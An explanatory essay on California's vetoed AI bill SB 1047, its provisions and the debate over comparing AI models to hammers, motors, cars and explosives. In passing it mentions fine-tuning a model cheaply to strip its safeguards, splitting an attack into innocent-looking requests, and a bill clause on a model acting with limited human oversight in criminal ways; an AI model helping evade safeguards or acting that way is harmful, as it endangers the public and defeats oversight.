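# The hammer and electric-motor analogies in the SB 1047 debate

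## What SB 1047 asked of model developers

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies training the largest AI systems to take precautions against catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Much of the debate was about opponents' comparison of AI models to ordinary tools. They said that nobody holds the manufacturer of a hammer or an electric motor liable for what other people do with it, and that whoever trains an AI model should be treated the same way. How well the analogy fits depends partly on what the bill required.

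ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* lists the use of an AI model to wipe out the state's electric grid among the scenarios behind SB 1047. The dispute is over whether the company that trained the model should answer for the damage as well as the attacker. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. The bill would have put part of the responsibility on the company, under conditions set out in its text.

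### Who is who, and two kinds of liability

A model is a trained AI program. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the program turns an input into an output. An application is a product or service that someone builds on a model for a particular purpose, such as a customer-service assistant. The developer is the company that trains the model. Other firms may build the applications, and users may use either the model or an application. Misuse means harmful use of a model by anyone other than its developer.

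The person attacking the grid could be a customer of the developer's own service, a customer of another firm's application, or someone running a private copy of the model. Private copies are possible when the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights for anyone to run and alter. A developer that keeps the weights private can close an attacker's account, but once it publishes them, it cannot recall the copies.

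The law has two main ways of making someone pay for harm. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm caused by carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft, cites California's general rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". This standard is usually called reasonable care. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin was writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Under strict liability, a defendant can owe damages without having been careless.

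In the grid example, a court deciding a negligence claim would consider what the developer tested before release, what it learned and which safeguards it added. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution would win, but under strict liability it might still have to pay. SB 1047 used the negligence standard, which is not always easy to apply to AI. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that courts may struggle with concepts such as foreseeability and blame when a system learns and acts on its own.

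### Which models the bill covered

The final version of SB 1047 sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), placed duties on developers of a "covered model". A newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) notes that the operations threshold came from a federal executive order. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill was aimed at future models.

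The two conditions cover the same training runs when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing is cheaper than that, a training run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, so only the cost condition matters. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that the agency could in practice raise the threshold for coverage but never lower it.

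Lower thresholds applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that spent less had no obligations under the bill.

The bill is less clear about who was responsible for a lightly altered copy of a model. thezvi thought the original developer remained responsible. But the enrolled bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out the cheap alterations an attacker could most easily afford. Other clauses suggest the opposite, because they required developers to explain how their tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning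 and the removal of safeguards.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already noticed that fine-tuning can alter a model with far less data than its original training used. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning on anything like the scale the bill allowed, so it made the operation thresholds adjustable.

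### Which harms counted

A "critical harm" was any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one had "caused or materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
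- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for mass casualties. An attack on the power grid would fall under the second item if it caused enough damage and the model had done more than offer general pointers.

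Three exclusions narrowed the list of harms. The first removed harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. Calvin added that the words "ordinary person" mattered because, if a model pieced together obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon, the harm would not be excluded merely because an expert could have found the papers. The second exclusion applied where someone had combined the model with other software and the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do. The third removed any harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

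### What developers had to do

The bill imposed duties on how developers acted, so a critical harm did not by itself put a developer in breach. Developers had to meet most of these duties before anything had gone wrong.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not open-weight copies on other people's machines. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol. It had to describe a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown, and precautions that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.

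Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make sure people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

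After a model's release, the bill required its developer to undergo yearly audits by an outside firm, starting in 2026, and to have a senior officer sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

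A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The text called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with a poor protocol might still show that it had been careful, and a good protocol did not guarantee a win.

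### Enforcement and penalties

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety duties. A first violation carried a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations carried up to 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages.

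The bill allowed civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm. The bill set no such condition for court orders. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, which overstates the limit. A court could have ordered a developer to correct a violation before that point, though, as Calvin notes, California law reserves such orders for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

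People injured in the blackout could not have sued under SB 1047, but they would have kept any claims they already had, because the bill did not change existing rights and remedies. thezvi argued that a careless developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe would face ruinous lawsuits with or without the bill. If so, the bill's main effects after a disaster would have been to give a court the developer's written protocol to examine and to give the Attorney General clear authority to bring a case.

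### How the text changed

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), legislators amended it ten times between March 20 and August 22, and some amendments replaced its central terms. People quoted in April were therefore attacking or defending a different text from people quoted in September. The table compares the California Legislature's April 16 and July 3 prints and the enrolled text.

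| | April 16 | July 3 | Enrolled text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or comparable performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | As in July |
| Fine-tuning that created a new developer | No threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| The danger | A "hazardous capability" | An unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm | An unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm |
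| The standard | Rule out a hazardous capability, or adopt a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| The company's signed declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Where it went | Frontier Model Division, a new state office | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |

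In the spring version, a developer's duties depended on what its model could do. A hazardous capability was one that people could use to cause any of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. It counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability qualified for what the April text called a limited duty exemption. Other developers had to adopt the full set of precautions. The Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, and an Assembly committee removed the exemption in June.

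The July version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings found that critics still described this as a duty to "prove" or "guarantee" safety while that wording was in the bill. It judged that reasonable assurance was probably a stricter standard than reasonable care, which replaced it. Courts have applied reasonable care for centuries, and its meaning is more settled. Brookings also pointed out that a perjury conviction in California requires a statement that the speaker knew to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime even under the earlier drafts.

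The August amendments, many of them similar to changes the AI company Anthropic had suggested, also changed which remedies required harm or an imminent threat. Under the July version, the state could have collected civil penalties without showing either, but a court could have ordered a model changed or deleted only if one was present. The enrolled text applied the requirement to civil penalties and removed it from court orders.

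The Assembly passed this version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected, among other things, that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than where people used them.

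## The critics' comparison with motors, hammers and other tools

Critics had been making the same complaint as Newsom since the spring, that the bill focused on a model's size rather than its use. In its simplest form, their argument was that a model is a general tool, and that the maker of a tool should not be held responsible for what other people do with it. They compared models to objects as different as electric motors and pencils, and did not all use the argument for the same purpose.

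### Technologies and applications

Andrew Ng, a founder of the AI research group Google Brain, used the electric motor as an example in a letter to his readers in June 2024, after the Senate had approved the bill. In the letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) distinguished technologies from applications. A technology is a tool that people can apply to many problems, and an application puts it to a specific use for particular customers. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, electric vehicle, dialysis machine or guided bomb built with one is an application.

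Ng asked readers to imagine a law that made the manufacturer liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully. He predicted that manufacturers would either close or make motors "so tiny as to be useless for most applications". The law might prevent some guided bombs, but people would also lose their blenders and dialysis machines. Ng preferred rules for each application, because a regulator can work out what makes a blender dangerous and how to make it safe, and can ban some applications altogether, such as certain munitions. The regulator could not judge the blender's safety by examining its motor. Ng thought the same was true of AI, and cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claim that safety is not a property of models.

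Ng's letter used the motor analogy against the spring draft's "hazardous capability" test. Legislators dropped the test, but on August 29, the day after the Assembly vote, he used the analogy again, against the final text, in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024). He also wrote that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack into a bank, and that a pencil manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech. In June, Ng had called safety a property of applications and not of technologies, but in August he made the milder claim that the safety of a general-purpose technology depends "much more on its downstream application than on the technology itself". Under the August wording, some of the danger may lie in the technology, which weakens the case for leaving it unregulated.

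Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the same distinction before the bill existed. In an AFP interview published in The Star as *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021), he said he generally favored "regulating a particular application rather than a technology". In testimony to the US Senate, LeCun (2023) said the development of AI was as foundational as that of the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile device. He said people would use it, like every technology, for both good and bad ends.

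LeCun applied this view to SB 1047 in a June 2024 post on X, which *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (Piper, 2024) quoted: "Regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation." On July 12, he praised an "excellent argument" by Ng against the bill in a post that *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduced. LeCun's own comparisons were with the basic inventions of computing, and he did not mention a motor or a hammer in any of these statements.

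*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that many opponents shared the underlying fear that developers would be liable for how customers deployed or modified a model. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that practical legislation would address specific uses, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams.

### Software, computers and cars

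Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and chief executive of the laboratory Answer.AI, had made a similar argument before Ng's letter in a comment to the bill's authors, part of which Willison (2024) quoted on April 29. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard described a model as general-purpose software and compared it to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. He argued that a model's creator, like a browser's developer, cannot rule out harmful use, and that if the law made the creators of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them.

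Ng expected motors to disappear or shrink, whereas Howard expected the tools to survive but fewer companies to control them. Howard thought this would make AI less safe because fewer outside experts could examine models for faults, and a failure at one of a few dominant companies would do more damage.

Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared models to databases. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview his firm published on June 19, Midha (2024) called models "neutral pieces of technology". He granted that they might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but said the basic methods of attack, such as deepfakes, misinformation and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their victim), were the same as before.

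Midha also objected to making a developer responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned or modified. He likened this to making a carmaker pay for "every accident" that drivers have after modifying their cars. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law directed at malicious users instead. The comparison overstates the bill's scope, because SB 1047 was concerned with catastrophes, not every accident. Midha also described the bill as requiring proof that a model could not possibly be misused, which is the misreading Brookings found among the bill's critics.

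A post on the newsletter From the New World used an unmodified car as its analogy. If a car malfunctions and kills its driver, the company may be liable, but if a customer deliberately runs someone over, the customer is responsible. The post argued that SB 1047 would abolish this distinction, and that existing liability for malfunctions already dealt with real safety problems.

In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagined legislators introducing a similar bill in 1984, around the time Apple launched the Macintosh. That bill would have made a computer's manufacturer liable for any major harm someone caused with it. Ball concluded that the computing industry would be profoundly different today.

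### The hammer and the kitchen knife

The hammer seems to have come late to the debate. The earliest identifiable critic to use it against SB 1047 is Jerry Hildenbrand, a senior editor at a technology site. In Android Central's *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*, published between the Assembly vote of August 28 and the veto, Hildenbrand wrote that the toolmaker "Stanley is not responsible for assault committed with a hammer". He said the same of Apple and crimes committed with a MacBook, and of Google, Meta and OpenAI and the misuse of their AI products. The article appeared nearly three months after Ng's motor comparison, and someone else may well have used a hammer earlier. The example is so familiar that it need not have a single origin, and it is best treated as shorthand for the argument.

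Hildenbrand called it a great idea to require reasonable security protections and a way to shut down a model's remote capabilities, and he wanted nationwide oversight of the industry. But he objected to corporate liability and to what he considered vague definitions of harm.

Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, had already made a comparison similar to the hammer in the *New York Times*. He told Metz and Kang (2024) that AI is like a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person. "We shouldn't try to put an off switch on a kitchen knife," he said. Thrun was objecting to the bill's shutdown requirement, which Hildenbrand liked. Hildenbrand had used the hammer against a different part of the bill.

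Several of these critics had commercial interests in AI, though that does not settle whether they were right. Ng runs an investment fund and chairs an AI company, Howard heads Answer.AI, and LeCun worked for Meta. Midha's firm, a16z (2024), told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

### The argument in five premises

None of the critics set out the argument step by step. Put together, their statements amount to this:

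1. A model is a general tool that people can use for many purposes.
2. Its good uses far outnumber its harmful ones.
3. Its maker cannot control what other people do with it.
4. If its maker were liable for misuse, society would lose many of the good uses.
5. The wrongdoer is the proper target of the law.

The conclusion is that a developer should not have to answer for the misuse of its model.

Most of this argument is that liability would destroy more good than it protects. The premise about the wrongdoer instead concerns who deserves the blame, so someone could accept it even if liability did no harm. Hildenbrand said it was just as wrong to hold the gunmaker Smith & Wesson responsible for what people do. Because a gun is a weapon with a fairly narrow range of uses, that claim rests almost entirely on blame, whereas his hammer comparison can also draw on the good that liability would destroy.

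Ng was the most explicit that good uses outnumber harmful ones. He gave no figures, but the claim is hard to dispute as a count. However, counting uses gives a homework question the same weight as an attack on the power grid, so the argument also depends on how bad the harmful uses could be. Midha addressed this by calling the safety concerns behind the bill largely science fiction, and LeCun similarly described a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. In September, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of AI's near-term capabilities, VentureBeat reported. Their view is a prediction about AI, and it could turn out to be wrong even if regulating applications is generally the better policy.

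The critics spoke about control in absolute terms. Howard wrote that a model's creator cannot "ensure" that nobody uses it harmfully, and Ng wrote that a provider cannot "guarantee" it. In a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill, eight California Democrats in Congress called it unreasonable to demand that developers "completely control" how people use their products, CJR reported. A developer without complete control may still be able to prevent much misuse, so the strength of the critics' premise depends on how much developers can prevent.

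The argument relies heavily on the claim that liability would deprive society of the good uses, and that depends on the kind of liability. Ng's imaginary law would impose strict liability, making the motor manufacturer pay for any harmful use, however careful it had been. Some manufacturers would plausibly close under such a law. SB 1047 did not go that far, even before the August amendments softened its standard to reasonable care. A manufacturer that only has to be careful has less reason to close.

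Ng (2024) answered this in a second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written while false certifications still carried a threat of perjury. Ng worried that a developer might take safeguards it genuinely believed were reasonable, only for a prosecutor to persuade a jury a few years later, after views about AI had changed, that they were not. Developers who could not predict a jury's verdict might therefore hold back a model even if they would have won in court. This worry remained after the perjury clause was removed, because it also applies to reasonable care.

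The critics also predicted different losses. In Ng's analogy, manufacturers stop making useful motors. Howard expected small developers to leave the field to large companies, and Midha expected developers to move to states or countries with more sensible rules. If Midha was right, California would lose the companies, but most of the world would keep the tools. That would be a serious loss for California, but a different one from losing the dialysis machines.

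Several critics held the wrongdoer responsible. Jeremy Nixon, chief executive of the startup Omniscience, said that bad actors should be punished for critical harms, not the laboratories that openly develop and distribute the technology. CalChamber said that existing law already holds bad actors accountable. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z cited federal laws against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It argued that another law aimed at AI would do little good because the conduct was already illegal.

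This premise supports the conclusion only if the wrongdoer alone should be held responsible. Someone could want the grid attacker in prison and still think that a careless developer should pay for part of the damage. Midha's "zero liability" rules this out and, read literally, would also remove claims that injured people might already have under ordinary law. His firm's letter was more cautious, describing developers' existing liability as limited and objecting to the bill for expanding it. The From the New World post accepted liability for malfunctions, and Ng accepted regulation of whoever makes the application.

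### Parts, finished tools, software and altered products

A motor is a component, and another manufacturer decides whether to put it in a blender or a bomb. The law can regulate that manufacturer instead of the motor maker, so of the critics' comparisons, this one most directly supports Ng's proposal to regulate applications. The analogy fits a model that another firm has built into, say, a customer-service assistant. It fits less well when a developer offers its own chatbot to the public, because the developer then makes both the component and the finished product. By Ng's own reasoning, a regulator could set safety rules for that developer as the maker of an application.

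A hammer is finished when it leaves the factory, and no second manufacturer comes between its maker and an assailant who uses it. This makes the hammer the clearest illustration of the idea that the wrongdoer alone is to blame, but for the same reason it gives little support to Ng's proposal. A hammer has users but no applications in his sense, which leaves only rules against hitting people. A model also differs from a hammer because fine-tuning on about a hundred examples can change what the model does.

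Unlike physical tools, software such as Howard's browser and word processor can be copied at almost no cost, and volunteers often write it and give it away. A motor manufacturer can raise its prices to cover insurance, but a volunteer who gives a program away can't. The software comparison therefore supports Howard's claim that liability would favor big companies. His argument was stronger in April, when the bill had no cost threshold, than in August. Few volunteers can spend $100 million on training a model, but many build on models that large companies have published, and they would suffer if those companies stopped publishing them.

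Midha compared models to a database and Ng compared them to a pencil, which are tools for storing information and expressing ideas. The analogies suggest that holding developers responsible for what people produce with a model means holding them responsible for those people's speech. That worry is reasonable for misinformation, which Midha had in mind, but less relevant to an attack on the power grid.

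The computer is useful to the critics mainly because of its history. In 1984, nobody could have listed everything people would later do with personal computers, so a law written around the harms then in view might have prevented benefits that nobody had imagined. Ball's Macintosh and LeCun's microprocessor support this point better than a motor or hammer can. The point is hard to test, because nobody can observe the computer industry that would have developed under Ball's imaginary law.

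Midha's modified car is the only one of these examples in which the user alters the product. It supports excusing a maker for changes that other people made, and it best fits an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. It does not apply to an attacker who uses a model as the developer supplied it.

The analogy to an unmodified car in From the New World does apply to that attacker, but only if malfunction can be clearly distinguished from misuse. When a car's brakes fail and its driver is killed, the car has clearly malfunctioned. It is less clear whether a model that gives an attacker precise instructions for disabling the grid has malfunctioned or has answered a question as its developer built it to do.

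In June, Piper had used a car to make the opposite point. She wrote that a company that builds a car far more dangerous than others and sells it without any safety testing will probably be liable when people die. A search engine that shows a killer detailed instructions probably will not be liable, largely because of Section 230, a federal law that shields online services. Piper asked which of the two an AI assistant more closely resembles.

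## The supporters' replies

Supporters of SB 1047 answered the tool analogy in different ways. Some accepted the comparison with engines and said it supported the bill. Others said the critics had misdescribed the bill, and some preferred a different comparison. The law professor Gabriel Weil wanted developers to face much the same liability that Ng had warned about.

### Engine makers and negligent designs

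In a July interview for Vox, Piper (2024) asked Wiener about the complaint that the bill was "like making the makers of engines liable for car accidents". "And they are," Wiener said. He added that people can sue an engine maker if something about the engine's design contributed to a crash, though they have to prove that the maker was negligent.

Wiener (2024) had already made the legal point without the engine analogy in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, his July 1 letter to the two investment firms. He wrote that people could sue any developer, large or small, under tort law (the law of negligence and other civil wrongs) if its model contributed to harm. SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models, so he considered its liability far narrower than the liability developers already faced. He told Piper that he had raised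 this with startup founders, investors and large technology companies and had never heard a rebuttal. His opponents did dispute it, and a16z's August letter described developers' existing liability as limited.

Wiener was willing to treat a model as a tool, but he rejected the idea that only a tool's user can be at fault. His example, however, is a badly designed engine involved in an accident, while the attacker on the power grid causes harm on purpose. The From the New World post accepted liability for malfunctions, so its opposition to the bill is compatible with everything Wiener said about engines.

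Nathan Calvin came closer to the disputed case in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on August 19. When the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about the analogy with an engine manufacturer, Calvin called it useful in some ways. He then imagined several possible engine designs, some of which would explode and injure other people when someone used the car in a certain way. Calvin thought a manufacturer that chose one of those designs despite having reasonable alternatives would be liable, even if the driver was misusing the car.

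This extends the argument to misuse, but the engine in Calvin's example still fails. The grid attacker instead resembles a driver who aims a car with a sound engine at a crowd. Applying Calvin's reasoning to AI requires specifying a safer design. The obvious candidate is a model that refuses to help with the attack but remains useful for other work. A motor manufacturer has no equivalent, because it cannot make a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb. So Calvin's reply is strong only if developers can build such a model at a reasonable cost. He acknowledged in the same interview that users can get around the safeguards on both open and closed models.

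Calvin also thought many people in the industry misunderstood their legal position. They knew that Section 230 protects online services in some circumstances, and wrongly concluded that nobody could sue them over software. Some relied on the disclaimers in open-source licenses, which he said could not waive the claims of outsiders who had never agreed to the license. He thought one purpose of the bill was to make companies notice a duty they already had.

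His observation weakens the argument, invited by Wiener's reply, that liability does not seem to drive useful tools off the market if developers already face broader liability than SB 1047 would have created and still release models. Companies that believe they are immune have no reason to hold anything back, so their releases are weak evidence of what they would do if they took the threat seriously. The law was also less settled than Wiener suggested, at least on product liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, wrote that courts were still unsure whether to treat AI models as products.

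### Care and guarantees

Wiener's letter also accused the critics of misdescribing the bill. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, had written that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

Wiener described the bill's duties as modest. He told Piper that a developer whose tests revealed a significant risk of catastrophe would have to try to reduce the risk but would not have to eliminate it. He had turned down proposals to require a license or impose strict liability. He gave a similar account on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticized the bill. Developers of the largest models, he wrote, had to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm and, if so, take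 "reasonable steps" to mitigate it.

Other supporters made the same complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill in *Fortune*. Li wrote that developers could not "predict every possible use of their model". In an open letter to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said her objections did not fit his understanding of what SB 1047 called for. Calvin said Li was also wrong to claim that the shutdown requirement applied to open-source models outside the developer's control.

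The supporters concede that developers cannot fully control what people do with a model, and treat this as irrelevant. Howard and Ng were right that nobody can guarantee harmless use, but a duty of care does not require a guarantee. The replies also weaken Ng's prediction that manufacturers would close, because that prediction assumed strict liability. They do not address the view that the attacker alone is to blame. Someone who holds that view would object to even a mild duty to prevent other people's crimes.

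The supporters' replies also do not fully answer Ng's fear of an unpredictable jury. Calvin said that people would have to work out over time how much testing and which safeguards were enough. Lofgren had objected that the standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener pointed to draft guidance on misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and to safety commitments developers had made to the White House and in Seoul. He added that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. That is a good reason to legislate early, but developers still would not have known how much testing a jury would later consider sufficient.

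Calvin estimated that complying would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training a model, or less than $10 million for a model just over the bill's threshold. He also argued that liability suits an uncertain danger because a company pays damages only if its model causes harm. Rodriguez thought it dismissive to suggest that the bill would cost nothing if the risks turned out not to be real. Calvin answered that people insure their houses without being certain of a fire, and that it is worth spending some money to guard against even a few percent chance of a very bad outcome.

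Wiener saw a contradiction in some opponents' position. He told Piper that they dismissed the risks as science fiction and then said they could not possibly be liable if these catastrophes happened. The two claims are more compatible than he suggested, because a company that expects no catastrophe still has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers. It might also worry about the penalties the bill allowed for smaller harms. Wiener's objection is stronger against anyone who predicts that liability for catastrophes alone would ruin the industry, because that liability costs little if catastrophes never happen.

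Wiener was not always accurate about the bill either. His July 1 letter said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The version of the bill printed two days later let the state collect civil penalties without showing any harm. Wiener also told Piper that someone who made "more than minimal changes" to a model would at some point have created a new model, for which the original developer was no longer liable. The July text set that threshold far above the small amount of fine-tuning an attacker would need to remove safeguards.

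The critics' complaint about modified models was fairer in the spring, before Wiener answered it partly by changing the bill. Brookings noted that under the May 16 version, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it, so Midha's comparison with modified cars was reasonable for that draft.

One worry about lost benefits remained after the bill was changed. Many startups build on models that Meta publishes, and Piper asked Wiener whether fear of liability would make Meta publish less. He replied that he had amended the rules on shutdowns and fine-tuning in response to open-source developers. Calvin accepted that people could raise this objection in good faith, but said the bill covered no existing model, including the largest version of Meta's Llama, so startups could keep building on those. For more powerful future models, he thought it wrong for a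 developer to publish one it had found to be dangerous and then disclaim all responsibility. Startups would still lose out if Meta withheld a safe model, and the dispute is over how often that would happen.

### Cars, explosives and bazookas

In June, Piper offered readers a choice between a car and a search engine. The comparison challenges the idea that calling something a tool settles who should pay for the harm it causes. Both are general tools in the critics' sense, and people use both mostly for good, but she thought that probably only the carmaker would have to pay. After the final votes, Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature* opened with the same pair.

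Her question means the critics must explain which features of a model, besides its many uses, make it resemble a hammer. It does not show that an AI assistant is more like a car, since someone who thinks an assistant mainly passes on information will choose the search engine and reach the critics' conclusion.

In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus answered Ng with the example of explosives. Like Ng's motors, explosives are useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others, but the law regulates how companies make and distribute them, who may buy them and what sellers must report. Marcus accepted that a technology can have many good uses, but denied that this is a reason to leave its makers unregulated.

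Explosives are a good precedent for the parts of SB 1047 that applied before any harm, such as testing, reporting and identity checks on large buyers of computing power. They are a weaker guide to who should pay after an attack, because restricting whom a company may sell to is different from making it pay for its customers' crimes. Marcus addressed payment separately, accusing Ng of leaving society to pay for harms of half a billion dollars, much as factories once did when they released toxic chemicals. But a factory's pollution comes from its own production, while a grid attack also requires someone else to decide to commit a crime, and the comparison leaves out that decision, which is what critics care about most.

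Marcus also accused Ng of wanting an "absolute free pass for AI". But Ng had proposed regulating applications, and was willing to ban some of them. They disagreed over whether the law should also impose duties on the makers of the underlying technology.

In an online discussion of the spring draft, one participant observed that the law forbids selling bazookas because of the obvious risk that buyers will use them to do harm. No general principle therefore protects every tool. Another participant concluded that people would have to determine whether a given AI product was more like a chainsaw or a bazooka, and that the bill offered a way to tell. Under the spring draft's "hazardous capability" test, a model was more like a bazooka if it made a listed catastrophe significantly easier to cause.

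This shifts the argument from analogies to evidence. It rejects the premise that all models are general tools of the same kind, but allows that most may be. The participants also found problems with the test. One asked about information already available in public libraries, which the draft largely addressed by asking how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model. A harder problem was a user who splits an attack into small tasks that each look innocent. Analyzing a program for weaknesses is ordinary security work, and a model that does it well could serve as an ordinary tool in each request and still help someone carry out the whole attack. Someone in the discussion also defended the tool analogy, pointing out that people may freely distribute laser cutters and computer-controlled milling machines even though users often bypass their safety switches.

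Someone who blames only the wrongdoer could also reject the bazooka comparison. Hildenbrand would not hold a gunmaker responsible for shootings, so proof that a model resembles a weapon would not by itself persuade him that its developer should be liable.

### Strict liability

Most supporters emphasized how little SB 1047 required, but Weil thought it should require more. In May 2024, he called the bill an important first step that fell short of its promise to protect the public, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024). He argued that creators of frontier models, the most advanced models, should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause.

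For frontier models, this is close to the law Ng imagined for motors. Weil therefore cannot reassure Ng by saying that a careful developer has nothing to fear. He has to argue that the liability would do more good than harm, and his reasons are largely economic. Under his position, a developer also could not reduce its liability by showing that it could not have controlled the attacker. Critics will find that unfair, and it is the point on which Weil differs most from Wiener, whose engine maker pays only for negligence. But Weil does not need to deny that models are general tools, or that most of their uses are good. He also does not have to excuse the attacker, since the law can punish one person for a crime and make another help pay for the damage.

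Wiener told Piper that he had rejected strict liability, although it was the rule for most product liability. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, published after the veto, described the bill as notably more modest than liability regimes in other industries. Marcus had wanted a stronger bill from the beginning and pointed out that SB 1047 gave individual citizens no new right to sue.

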